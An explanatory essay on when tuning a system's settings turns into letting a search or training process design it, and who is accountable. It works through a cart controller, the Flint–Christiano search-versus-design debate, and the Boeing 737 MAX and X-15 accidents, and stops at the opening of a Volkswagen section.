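# When tuning a system becomes delegating its design, and who is responsible

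## What is tuning, and what is letting a search produce the design?

Tuning means choosing values for the settings of a design whose structure and rationale a person has already worked out. A technician who turns the idle screw on an old carburettor is tuning, and so is an engineer who changes a number in a gearbox's software. The car industry calls this calibration. In a search, people state a goal, and a computer produces the design by trying or adjusting many candidates and keeping the ones that score best. Neural networks are produced this way, and engineers now also use search to design controllers, the components that turn sensor readings into commands for a motor.

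Tuning a system and letting a search design it differ by degree, and both produce a file of numbers that somebody loads into a machine. An engineer who has tuned a machine can usually explain why it works, but after a search, the engineer can sometimes report only that the result scored well. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers disagree about where tuning becomes design by search, how much checking the result then needs, and who is responsible when it injures somebody.

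### One cart, two controllers

A motorised cart runs along a straight rail. Ten times a second, a sensor measures its position and a controller sends the motor a speed command to bring the cart to a mark and hold it there.

An engineer can build the controller from a one-line formula:

speed = K × (target position − measured position)

If K is 2 per second, a cart 30 centimetres short of the mark gets a command of 60 centimetres per second, and a cart 5 centimetres short gets 10, so it slows down as it arrives. K is a *setting*, of the kind control engineers call a gain. The cart creeps if K is too small, but if K is too large it runs past the mark before the next reading, turns round, and runs past it again. The engineer can explain why the formula works (the command always points towards the mark and shrinks with the distance) and can find the safe values of K with a short calculation.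 Such reasons, for every part of a design, make up its *design rationale*.

The other controller is a small neural network that receives the same two numbers, target and measured position. Each of its sixteen intermediate units multiplies the two numbers by its own two constants, adds a third, and replaces any negative result with zero. To produce the output, the network multiplies each of the sixteen results by another constant, sums the products, and adds one last constant. That makes 65 adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and nobody could say in advance what any single one of them is for.

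The weights start out random and *training* adjusts them, so nobody sets them one at a time. A computer simulates the cart under the current weights, computes a score, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The score is the *objective*, the measure that the process has to raise or lower. For the cart, it could be the average distance from the mark plus a small penalty for motor effort. The *optimiser* is the procedure that picks the next candidate. The *search space* is the set of all candidates it could return, here every possible combination of 65 numbers. For the one-line formula, it is just a range of values for K.

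*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control engineering, uses one template for both tuning and design by search: a controller with adjustable numbers θ, an objective J(θ), and the goal of finding the θ that minimizes J. It reserves the term "controller tuning" for cases in which a person has fixed the controller's structure. The formula then contains knowledge of the machine, and θ typically holds between a few and several tens of numbers, which an engineer can often interpret. In practice the two differ in their guarantees. A tuned controller inherits its properties from its fixed structure, whereas the tutorial lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) without a model of the machine.

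Schoellig and colleagues also try both approaches on a cart that carries a pole. Tuning one gain of a hand-made balancing controller took five trials, each with 30 seconds of data. The neural network needed many trial-and-error interactions, and its performance sometimes got worse along the way. The comparison is loose, because the network also had to swing the pole up before balancing it. But people shaped the outcome in both cases. In the tuning example, someone chose an objective that counts tracking error ten times as heavily as motor effort.

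### From setting a number to searching for the method

People can hand over more or less of this work. Here are the steps for the cart, in order of how much of the design the process supplies.

| Step | On the cart | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a constant by hand | An engineer picks K | The formula, the value, the tests, whether to deploy |
| Automatic tuning | A program tries values of K and keeps the best | The formula, the permitted range, the objective, the tests, whether to deploy |
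| Choosing a structure by search | A program tries different formulas as well as different constants | What counts as a formula, the objective, the simulator or data, the tests, whether to deploy |
| Training weights | An optimiser adjusts all 65 numbers | The shape of the network, the objective, the training conditions, the tests, whether to deploy |
| Searching for the algorithm | A program looks for a new way of producing controllers | The goal, the scoring, the budget, usually the tests and whether to deploy |

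The University of Utah's *Notes PID Tuning* teaches students the classic method of tuning by hand, which comes from Ziegler and Nichols. The engineer slowly raises the gain until the machine begins to oscillate, records that value, and uses half of it as a starting point. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, defines a file format for calibration values that can also hold each value's history. Each entry in the history must give a state, a date and the name of the user who set the state. The states run from "changed" through "calibrated" and "checked" to "completed", which means ready for production. A company that keeps this history can name the person who declared a single number in an engine's software finished.

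Automatic tuning takes over the trial and error but leaves the other design decisions to people. In *Towards Autonomous Commissioning of Industrial Drives via Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Petrovic, Susto and Cenedese (2026) tuned two gains in a real motor drive. Each gain could be any whole number from 500 to 10,000, which gives about 90 million combinations. The optimiser had between 15 and 100 trials, which took from a minute and a half to twelve minutes. After 30 trials, the drive followed the requested current about 30% more closely than with the technicians' settings, but overshot it roughly twice as far. People had chosen the controller, the range, four measures of quality, and the priorities for picking one winner when the measures conflicted. Random guessing within the same range did about as well on tracking error after 30 trials. One motor running without a load is too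 little to generalise from, but the result suggests that the choice of controller and range accounted for much of the improvement in tracking.

When the process also picks the form of the controller, the engineer no longer starts with reasons for the design. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and rewrite short programs for landing a simulated spacecraft. They scored each program by its average reward over ten landings and had the model produce the next batch from the best ones. The result shows that a search can produce a program an engineer can read. The final program has 59 lines, divides the descent into three altitude bands and uses simple thresholds in each, such as a rate of fall above which the main engine fires. It succeeded in 70% of landings, compared with 60% for a trained network of about 10,000 weights. However, the network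 earned a higher average reward (214 against 144), and Guo and colleagues had trained it with default settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

However, the engineer reads it afterwards and has to work out the reasons instead of remembering them. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) goes further, claiming that a system which selects its own architecture is "doing something qualitatively different" from one that receives its architecture from a practitioner, even when the parts are identical. That seems too strong as a claim about behaviour, since the same 59 lines would land the craft exactly as often if a human programmer had written them. The origin does affect whether anybody had reasons for those lines before they ran.

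Training weights also gives up readability, at least by default. In a conventional drone, according to *VLN on the Fly* (2026), a chain of controllers handles position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate, and engineers tune each one to the drone's mass, inertia, motors and thrust limits. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, replace the whole chain with one network of 2,084 weights. They generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors, trained a separate teacher network for each, and then trained the small network to imitate all the teachers, without anyone writing down how far a drone should tilt to move sideways. The network flew ten different real quadrotors, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without retraining.

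People still made many decisions in that project, including the reward, the range of simulated drones, the size of the network and the flight tests. Eschmann and colleagues also tuned the reward, especially the bonus for staying in the air and the penalty for a failed flight. So people still tune when a search produces the design, but they adjust the objective instead of the machine. The training process also has its own settings, called hyperparameters, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* describes the human hours spent on them as a "tax" on the performance of every such system.

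At the far end, the process searches for the method itself. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes an automated research system for improving learning algorithms. Older techniques for finding network architectures or learning algorithms mostly picked from a space that people had defined. The newer system works with ideas in ordinary language and tests them by running code, so nobody lists the candidates in advance. Researchers still shape the result through specifications, evaluation and feedback. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI-driven algorithm discovery for computer systems, groups its advice under those three headings and identifies ambiguous instructions as a main source of failure. Too much detail also hurts the search. On one problem, exposing the simulator's internals led the language model to waste its attempts on tuning irrelevant details instead of improving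 the algorithm.

How much people decide at this end varies even within one project. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes a language model of about 7 billion weights that researchers built using AI agents throughout. Nine core contributors rated the agents' autonomy from 1 to 5. At level 1 AI helps with single steps, at level 4 it works alone towards objectives that humans set, and at level 5 it also forms the objectives. Ratings averaged 1.9 for designing the architecture, 2.0 for designing the learning algorithm, and 4.0 for running and monitoring experiments. Eight of the nine put deployment at level 4, where AI handles staged release and rollback within limits that people authorise. In every row of the table a person decides whether to deploy, but that decision can thus be reduced to setting limits. These ratings are opinions, and the contributors did not always agree. For model evaluation,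 seven gave a 4 and one gave a 1.

### Verification and validation

Suppose the specification says that the cart must stop within one centimetre of the mark in two seconds. *Verification* checks that the product meets its specification, so an engineer runs the cart a few hundred times and measures where and when it stops. *Validation* checks that the specification itself is right. If the cart carries open beakers, it can pass every run and still spill them, because the specification doesn't limit how hard it may brake. ASAM's glossary ties validation to the needs of "identified end users", who in this case are the people who need the beakers to arrive full.

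Validation matters more when a search produces the design. An engineer who works out a braking rule by hand may well think about whether the beakers will spill. An optimiser selects only for the objective, so if spills do not affect the score, the rule it finds will avoid them only by chance.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Suppose the cart with the neural network breaks a technician's finger. *Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask. The manager who approved the network, for example, has to tell the safety inspector why. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame or credit. An engineer who skipped the tests to leave early deserves some of the blame. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm. The manufacturer may have to pay the technician even if everybody took reasonable care. One person can have all three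 or only one, so the manager may owe the inspector an explanation without having done anything wrong.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, states in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) that an AI system "is not accountable for anything". The roadmap holds the system's designer and maintainer accountable unless the law assigns the duty to someone else, and it says that responsibility moves from the operator towards the designer as automation takes over tasks from people. It does not cover the ethical use of AI, so it establishes who must do the explaining but not who deserves blame.

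The duty is easiest to assign when the system stays as its designer left it. The FAA therefore separates *learned* AI, which the designer fixes before use, from *learning* AI, which keeps adapting in operation. The cart's network is learned, since its weights don't change after loading. The drone network from *RAPTOR* is harder to classify. Its weights are also fixed, but it uses an internal memory to adapt to an unfamiliar drone within milliseconds of taking control.

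### Why the difference matters

A duty to explain can be met only if somebody has an explanation. The FAA writes in its roadmap that conventional methods of aviation safety assurance "assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the system design", and that such explanations do not carry over readily to AI. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* entry on machine learning states more directly that assuring the safety of these systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

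Courts and safety arguments have usually assumed that engineers can explain their design. When a product's design is alleged to be dangerous, a court can ask the engineers why they chose it over an alternative. A safety argument for a machine commonly explains why each part will do its job. The engineer with the one-line formula can answer in both settings. The engineer with the 65 weights can produce the objective, the training record and the test results, but not the simple and accurate story of how the system works that Alex Flint describes in *Search versus design* (2020). The FAA still holds the developer of an AI system responsible for its performance and requires the developer to be able to show that the performance is acceptable.

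## Where does tuning end and design begin?

Someone who receives a controller as a file of numbers can't tell from the file whether a person tuned it or a search designed it. They could ask how many numbers the process chose, whether each one means anything, whether one safety argument holds for every permitted value (a *whole-range argument*), and how much information the process could have put into the controller. They could also ask somebody for the design rationale. On the cart, all five questions separate the one-line formula from the neural network, but in other cases, some of them ordinary, the answers conflict.

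### How many settings, and what they mean

The easiest way to tell tuning from design is to count the adjustable numbers, and people were suspicious of designs with many of them before machine learning existed. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) cites physicist Freeman Dyson's story about showing Enrico Fermi a calculation in 1953. Fermi was unimpressed by how well the numbers agreed and quoted the mathematician John von Neumann as saying, "With four parameters I can fit an elephant". When a design has enough adjustable numbers, a good fit is poor evidence that anyone understands what is being fitted.

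However, the paper's own result undermines counting parameters, because a single parameter is enough to fit any dataset. That parameter can be tens of thousands of digits long, and its digits hold the information that other methods would spread over many parameters.

Language models provide a less contrived example. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes training 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, in a version of Qwen2.5 with 8 billion weights. The tuned model scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On harder mathematics tests, the method kept 90% of the usual improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters. Calibrating a gearbox involves setting more than 13 numbers, but there is no reason to expect any of these 13 to mean something on its own.

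Counting settings can also make tuning look like design. Suppose the cart carries different loads in a warehouse that is sometimes cold, and its engineers store a separate gain for each of 40 loads at each of 20 temperatures. That makes 800 settings, but a technician can explain any of them ("the gain for 12 kilograms at 5 degrees").

So it seems better to ask whether the number has a clear meaning, in the sense that someone can say beforehand what changing it would do to the machine. Knowing what it would do to the arithmetic is not enough. One commenter on Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* pointed out that on a lax definition every ordinary neural network is interpretable, because its components are simple arithmetic. A schoolchild could check the sum that each unit in the cart's network does, but nobody can say in advance whether raising the thirty-first weight will make the cart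 stop sooner.

An engineer can know exactly what a setting does and still not know how far it can safely go. That takes a calculation.

### One argument for every permitted value

The calculation needs a more realistic motor. Suppose the cart doesn't reach its new speed at once but approaches it through two lags, one with a time constant of a second and the other of half a second. It settles at half the commanded number. Control engineers write the path from command to position as

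1 / (s(s + 1)(s + 2))

where s stands for the rate of change. The s on its own turns speed into position, and the other two factors are the lags. If the command is K times the distance to the mark, the cart's behaviour depends on the values of s that make this polynomial zero:

s(s + 1)(s + 2) + K = s³ + 3s² + 2s + K

Each such value, called a root, corresponds to a motion that changes over time like e^(st). Engineers call the system *stable* if every root has a negative real part, because these motions then die away and the cart settles on the mark.

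The Routh–Hurwitz test checks for stability without finding the roots. A cubic s³ + as² + bs + c passes exactly when a, b and c are positive and a × b is larger than c. Here a × b is 3 × 2 and c is K, so the cart is stable for every K between 0 and 6.

The roots move smoothly as K changes, so the cart can become unstable only when the real part of some root passes through zero, where s = iω for some real number ω. Substituting this into the polynomial gives two equations, ω³ = 2ω and K = 3ω², which are both satisfied only when K = 0 or K = 6. Just above K = 0 the roots are close to −K/2, −1 and −2, all negative, and no root's real part can reach zero again until K = 6. At K = 6 the cart swings back and forth every 4.4 seconds and never settles, and above 6 the swings grow.

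An engineer does this once and can then give the technician a dial that stops short of 6. Much the same algebra gives one formula for all 800 gains in the table, as long as the load and temperature don't change during a run. If the two lags have rates *a* and *b* (1 and 2 above) and the cart still settles at half the commanded speed, the upper limit for K is 2(a + b). For example, a load that doubles the slower lag to two seconds lowers the limit from 6 to 5.

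The argument is about the model, but the real cart's controller acts ten times a second instead of continuously. Holding each command for a tenth of a second works like an extra delay of about a twentieth of a second, which alone lowers the limit on K from 6 to roughly 5.2. Engineers leave a margin for such differences. The Ziegler–Nichols recipe, for example, would set K to 3, half the model's limit.

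A network could replace the formula, with 10 inputs (the last five readings each of target and measured position), 64 intermediate units and one output. Each intermediate unit has 10 weights and a constant, and the output has 64 weights and a constant, so there are 769 numbers in total. Nobody knows in advance a comparable region of values that guarantees the cart will be stable. An engineer can examine one trained network and perhaps prove something about it, but the next training run produces different numbers, and the engineer has to start again.

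A whole-range argument becomes possible again if the network chooses only the gain and a line of ordinary code keeps it between 0.1 and 1.3. The network can then change the gain from moment to moment, which the Routh–Hurwitz test doesn't allow for. Another standard result, the circle criterion, does, and in the same model it guarantees that the cart settles however the gain moves between those limits. The guarantee holds for every possible set of network weights, so nobody needs to understand them. However, the limits exclude most of the range that a fixed gain could use. Whether a whole-range argument exists therefore depends more on the structure around the numbers than on whether a person or an optimiser picked them.

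### How much information a search can contribute

If a program picks K from the 59 values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 5.9, its choice contributes at most log₂ 59, or about 5.9, bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so six questions would be enough to identify the chosen value. People supplied the rest of the controller, however long the program runs.

*On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) gives the standard estimate of a network's size in bits, which is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter. At 8 bits each, 769 weights take up 6,152 bits, about a thousand times as many as the choice of K takes. That allows about 10^1852 different weight files.

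The figure of 6,152 bits is an upper limit on the design work that training did. Suppose a program draws a thousand networks at random, tries each on the simulated cart and keeps the best. The winning file still has 6,152 bits, but picking one candidate out of a thousand is only about 10 bits of choice. Everything else in the file came from the random number generator. Ordinary training uses more information from each trial, but it also begins with random weights, and traces of them can remain in the final network.

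About 296 of the file's 6,152 bits also make no difference to the cart, because they record only the order of the 64 units. Reordering the units together with their weights gives a different file but exactly the same controller.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained language models on increasingly large datasets and found that the amount they memorised stopped rising at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, although each parameter took up 16 bits. Higher numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The result depends heavily on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar experiment, with random labels and 96 training runs, and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. If those rates applied to the cart's network, which is much smaller and of a different kind, it could store between 600 and 2,800 bits. That range would describe only the network's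 capacity, because neither experiment measures how much of a particular controller came from its training.

A low upper bound is more informative to an inspector than a high one. If the search could contribute only 5.9 bits, it can't have supplied the design. The measure also detects the single-parameter trick, since a number with ten thousand digits holds about 33,000 bits, far more than the cart's network does. But it doesn't measure how much difference a choice makes. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained hold only 208 bits, which was presumably enough because the 8 billion other weights already contained most of what the model needed to solve the problems.

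### Whether anyone can give the reasons

Flint draws the line between tuning and design at understanding. In *Search versus design*, he describes design as a loop of *construction*, which means putting existing materials together until something works, and *factorisation*, which means rearranging the result into parts, each with a short explanation of what it does. For example, a programmer might take forty lines out of a long program and label them "finds the lowest point of a curve, given a place to start". The programmer can then use the label and forget the forty lines.

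The story has to be simple and accurate. Flint considers it accurate if people can treat the part as though it were as simple as the story without being harmed or surprised. He calls a part with such a story an *abstraction layer*. A whole machine is comprehensible if it consists of comprehensible parts with limited glue between them. A car is comprehensible in this sense, but a tree isn't, even after centuries of study.

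Designers who do too much construction end up with a system so tangled that nobody can safely change it. They can also do too much factorisation too early, inventing elaborate parts before they know how their materials behave.

Shortly before, in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Flint had compared search to a chopstick factory in which one department makes sticks of all shapes and another only sends back scores. In the later essay, he describes search as construction without factorisation. Most workable designs are unwieldy, and trial and error works as well on them as on tidy ones, so a search that doesn't reward comprehensibility will usually return something hard to understand.

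Flint's direct evidence about human design is thin, since it comes from one programmer watching himself. He spent about five hours over three days writing a small program and noted every ten minutes what he was doing. The work felt like following recipes he already knew and hardly like optimisation, and his goal became clearer as he went. Flint says that he couldn't observe what went on below awareness. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested in the comments that designers probably search through mental models all the time without noticing.

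Christiano also proposed a sharper version of the test, which is whether the thing works because of the story or because of the evaluation. The cart's formula works because an engineer reasoned about distances and speeds, while the network works because training kept whatever scored well, even if somebody explains it afterwards. Flint was not convinced that the story had to come first. He replied that an air conditioner doesn't run because of its manual, which the manufacturer may write last, and that what matters is whether the manual accurately describes how the machine works.

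This disagreement affects who can answer for a design. One example is the 59-line program that a language model evolved to land a spacecraft. If Flint is right, an engineer who correctly works out why the program lands the craft can explain it to an inspector as well as an author could have. By Christiano's test, the program is still a product of search even then. Both agree that having a search produce designs and explanations together wouldn't solve the problem, because the search can't distinguish faithful explanations from ones that merely sound right.

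Flint proposes automating design, so that computers would build parts together with the stories that explain them, piece by piece. Rohin Shah, who created the Alignment Newsletter, found the description of design roughly right but thought the proposal was much like existing plans to have humans check an AI system's work as it goes along.

It also matters who has to understand the reasons. One commenter imagined sending a pile of smartphones to Isaac Newton, who could not have worked out much about them. Flint replied that comprehensibility depends on both the machine and its documentation. By that standard, a company can lose the rationale for a hand-made design if the drawings are gone and the engineers have retired. The next person to adjust it is then in much the same position as the owner of a trained network.

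### Systems that mix the two

Real systems contain both design and search. Vaniver, a commenter on Flint's earlier post, illustrated this with two game-playing programs from Google DeepMind. AlphaZero combines a trained network with a hand-written procedure for looking ahead through possible moves, and its programmers gave it the rules of each game. (Looking ahead is also called "search", but it chooses moves, not designs.) MuZero learns its own model of the game, and it matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. Vaniver argued that training gives Go programs a very large advantage at the lower level, and that handing over the upper level as well, as in MuZero, adds much less. If so, people might be able to keep designing the upper level themselves without losing much performance.

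Another commenter thought this reasoning applied too widely, since people also wrote the learning algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. If AlphaZero counts as a hybrid, then so do OpenAI Five and many current plans for building general AI. Someone in the thread accepted that conclusion, arguing that only biological evolution is search "all the way up" and that human design nearly always includes some search. Design still differs from search in that a designed part comes with an explanation of why it will work, while a search only yields whatever it happened to find.

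Flint liked the AlphaZero example and conceded that search is fine wherever it is safe. He noted that the self-driving cars of 2020 were largely designed, with search confined to perception and parts of planning. But he objected to building a sophisticated AI system by search *from end to end*. He wanted people to design at least part of the basic architecture, even if the finished system then searches for explanations and plans of its own. A commenter who worked on an architecture with a readable, hand-written learning algorithm replied that the safety problems were still very hard in that case.

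I think the objection works against sorting whole systems into two categories, but not against classifying each part separately. In the cart whose network may only choose a gain between 0.1 and 1.3, people designed the formula and the limits, and a search produced the network's way of choosing a gain within those limits.

### Where the tests give different answers

Running all five tests on several versions of the cart, and on the 13 trained numbers, gives the following results.

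| Case | Settings | Clear meanings? | Whole-range argument? | Ceiling on information | Design rationale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gain, 59 values | 1 | Yes | Yes, for stability | 5.9 bits | Yes |
| Table of gains, 59 values each | 800 | Yes | Yes, for stability | About 4,700 bits | Yes |
| Network that drives the motor | 769 | No | None known | 6,152 bits | For the training, not the weights |
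| Network that picks a limited gain | 769 | No | Yes, for stability | 6,152 bits | For the formula and limits only |
| Numbers trained by Morris and colleagues | 13 | No | None known | 208 bits | For the training, not the numbers |

The table of gains looks like a product of search if we count its settings or bits, but like ordinary calibration if we consider what its entries mean. There is a sound argument that the network with a limited gain is stable, but no explanation for any of its weights.

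All five tests miss what happens when someone raises the single gain K from 0.3 to 3. Both values are well inside the stable range, and the formula stays the same. But with the slow motor and K at 0.3, the cart approaches the mark slowly and never passes it, which is true for any K up to about 0.38. With K at 3, a cart that starts 30 centimetres away goes about 17 centimetres past the mark before it turns back, so it would hit a technician's hand 10 centimetres beyond the mark.

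The whole-range argument was correct about stability, but the hazard here is a collision, for which the permitted range ends at 0.38, not 6. The description of the formula, "The command points towards the mark and shrinks with the distance", also fails. It suggests that the cart slows down in time, and anyone who relies on that at K = 3 gets the kind of surprise that Flint's definition of accuracy rules out. Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known case of changed settings creating a new hazard.

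The tests are useful to different people. An auditor can count settings and bits without the engineers' help, so these counts are good for deciding where to look first, but both can raise false alarms and miss dangerous changes. Meaning matters most to the technician, who has to know what turning the dial will do. A whole-range argument is most useful to whoever approves changes, because it lets other people adjust a value later without a new review. But it must specify the hazard it covers, and it is only as reliable as the model behind it.

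The design rationale matters most for accountability, and it is the hardest of the five to check. Engineers can give a clear explanation and be wrong. While writing his small program, Flint received an error code that by convention means "access forbidden", so he spent some time trying to fix the login. The cause was that the project he had asked about didn't exist yet, which he discovered only by trying the names of projects that did and did not exist.

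## What happened when a change of settings changed the design?

### The 737 MAX: from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing's 737 MAX handled poorly near a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the wings' angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. One setting limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser each time it activated.

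That limit was originally 0.6 degrees, and MCAS worked only at high speed when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high. Then test pilots found that the plane also handled badly near stalls at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the plane, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after the crashes. Boeing also dropped the G-force condition for the low-speed version, because a slow approach to a stall produces little G-force.

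The new limit made sense to an engineer thinking about stalls, because it let MCAS do the same job at lower speeds. The force on a tail surface grows roughly in proportion to its angle and to the square of the plane's speed, so at half the speed the tail needs about four times the angle to push the nose down as hard. The new limit of 2.5 degrees is about 4.2 times the old limit of 0.6 degrees.

The hazard changed because MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle during an ordinary climb, the old version would have done nothing, because the G-force was normal. The new version pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it. One activation at the new limit moved the stabiliser further than four at the old limit, and the stabiliser's force grows as a diving plane picks up speed. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018,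 a faulty sensor set MCAS off more than 20 times, and the crash killed 189 people. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, MCAS activated four times and 157 people died.

An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover the low-speed version of MCAS. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design, certification* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found the higher limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified. Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "Major", and the investigators, quoted by the aviation website AirInsight, concluded that this rating did not require the company to analyse the failure more rigorously.

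However, Boeing's engineers did discuss the danger. In December 2015 one of them asked whether a single failed sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his adjustments, another engineer asked about faulty sensor data. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but in both crashes it kept running. A review meeting that month decided that other systems would react to such a failure and that MCAS was "small in comparison". The minutes describe all the resulting changes as minimal and rule out further flight tests.

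Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended activation as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault, and respond within four seconds. In a simulator session in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in internal documents from 2015 to 2018 but never told the FAA. The session took place more than three years before the redesign, so the higher limit can't have been the only source of danger. The US National Transportation Safety Board also found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with the other warnings that a failed sensor sets off.

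Two senior managers of the 737 MAX programme approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew. Boeing told the committee that it had told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had seen the new version working during test flights. In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". If that is right, Boeing could quadruple the limit and leave its safety documents out of date without breaking any rule that the FAA could identify.

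Boeing shared the fault with others. The sensor on the Lion Air plane was badly calibrated. Investigators traced the error to the repair firm that had refurbished the sensor and found that the airline's mechanic had missed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The repair firm denied that this made it responsible for the accident. Indonesian investigator Nurcahyo Utomo counted nine contributing factors and told reporters that the crash might not have happened if any one of them had been absent, according to Malaysiakini.

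The criminal case was about what Boeing told the FAA, not the quality of the design. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in March 2022. In 2024 the department concluded Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge in Texas rejected the plea deal. The two sides then made a non-prosecution agreement worth $1.1 billion, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. Lawyers for victims' families said they would appeal.

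In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for compensation in the civil cases over the Ethiopian crash. The first jury to hear one of these cases, also in November 2025, therefore had to decide only the amount, not the product liability question of whether the design was defective. It awarded more than $28 million to the family of one passenger.

### The X-15: a gain that adjusted itself

People at a Boeing meeting approved the new number. One of the three X-15s, the rocket planes that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968, changed its own gains during flight.

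There was a good reason for this. At the top of a flight the air is so thin that the control surfaces have almost no effect. During the descent the air thickens within seconds, and the same movement of a surface turns the plane much more sharply. The highest safe gain therefore falls as the plane descends, as it would for the cart if somebody loaded it mid-run.

The aircraft's controller, Honeywell's MH-96, searched for that limit as it flew. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the rule it followed. The controller filtered its own output to pick out the frequencies at which instability would first appear, measured the size of what was left, and subtracted a fixed threshold:

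y = |filtered output| − threshold

The controller lowered the gain when y was positive, which meant the plane was starting to oscillate, and raised it when y was negative. On the cart, this would mean keeping K just below its limit of 6 instead of leaving a margin. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with conventional controllers, especially during re-entry.

The rule relied on the filtered signal to detect oscillation, but the signal was sometimes misleading. Electrical noise resembled oscillation and drove the gain down. A large, slow command could fill the range of the electronics and hide a real oscillation, so the gain went up when it should have come down. NASA had seen both faults before the accident. On two flights the pilot briefly lost control of the plane's roll.

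Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give a timeline for the flight of 15 November 1967. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began arcing, which disturbed the plane's electrical system for almost three minutes. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported computer and instrument faults, and the plane drifted off its heading. At 10:34:01 he reported that he was in a spin. The plane came out of the spin 29 seconds later, upside down and diving at 45 degrees.

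Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into a *limit cycle*, an oscillation that neither dies away nor keeps growing. It swung the control surfaces back and forth at 26 degrees per second, as fast as they could move. At that speed the surfaces lag behind their commands, which lowers the highest safe gain, as delay does on the cart. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

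Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident by cutting the effectiveness of the right-hand control surface by 80%. The simulated plane drifted, dived and spun much as the real one had, and the MH-96 could not adjust its gains to recover. A controller designed with modern methods recovered from the same fault. They conclude that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely with such a controller.

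That conclusion goes further than the simulation supports. The 80% loss is a stand-in for an electrical fault whose effect on the control surfaces nobody measured. The real plane also came out of its spin, but the simulated one never did, so the simulation can't show whether the modern controller would have saved the plane in the dive that followed, when the real MH-96 did its worst damage.

Barshi and colleagues blame the oscillation for the plane's destruction but find other causes for the emergency that came before it. Managers had not required tests of the experiment's motor under high-altitude conditions because they did not class it as critical to flight. Ground controllers saw corrupted data and kept telling Adams he was looking "real good". One of his main instruments had two display modes, and he probably misread it. He also left the MH-96 engaged when he switched to manual control.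 Barshi and colleagues think disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation, and that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted the mission.

The engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, but they had considered this harmless on its own, according to NASA (2015). Engineers of the time could have predicted the oscillation with describing function analysis, a largely pencil-and-paper method for working out when a control system will oscillate. Jeb Orr, who worked on NASA's later review of the accident, warned that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

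Nobody chose the gain that the MH-96 was using when the plane broke up, but people had chosen the rule for adjusting it and the range it could move in, and had decided to keep flying with a known tendency to oscillate. They could have been asked to justify those choices. For its new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, NASA kept a conventional controller with fixed gains and added a simple adaptive part with "direct ties to classical stability margins". In 2013, engineers tested it in a fighter jet on more than 100 simulated launch trajectories.

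### Volkswagen and Bosch: a window of 18 degrees

Boeing's engineers and the X-15's designers were trying to make their aircraft easier to fly. In the diesel scandal, people at a carmaker used settings to get around a rule.

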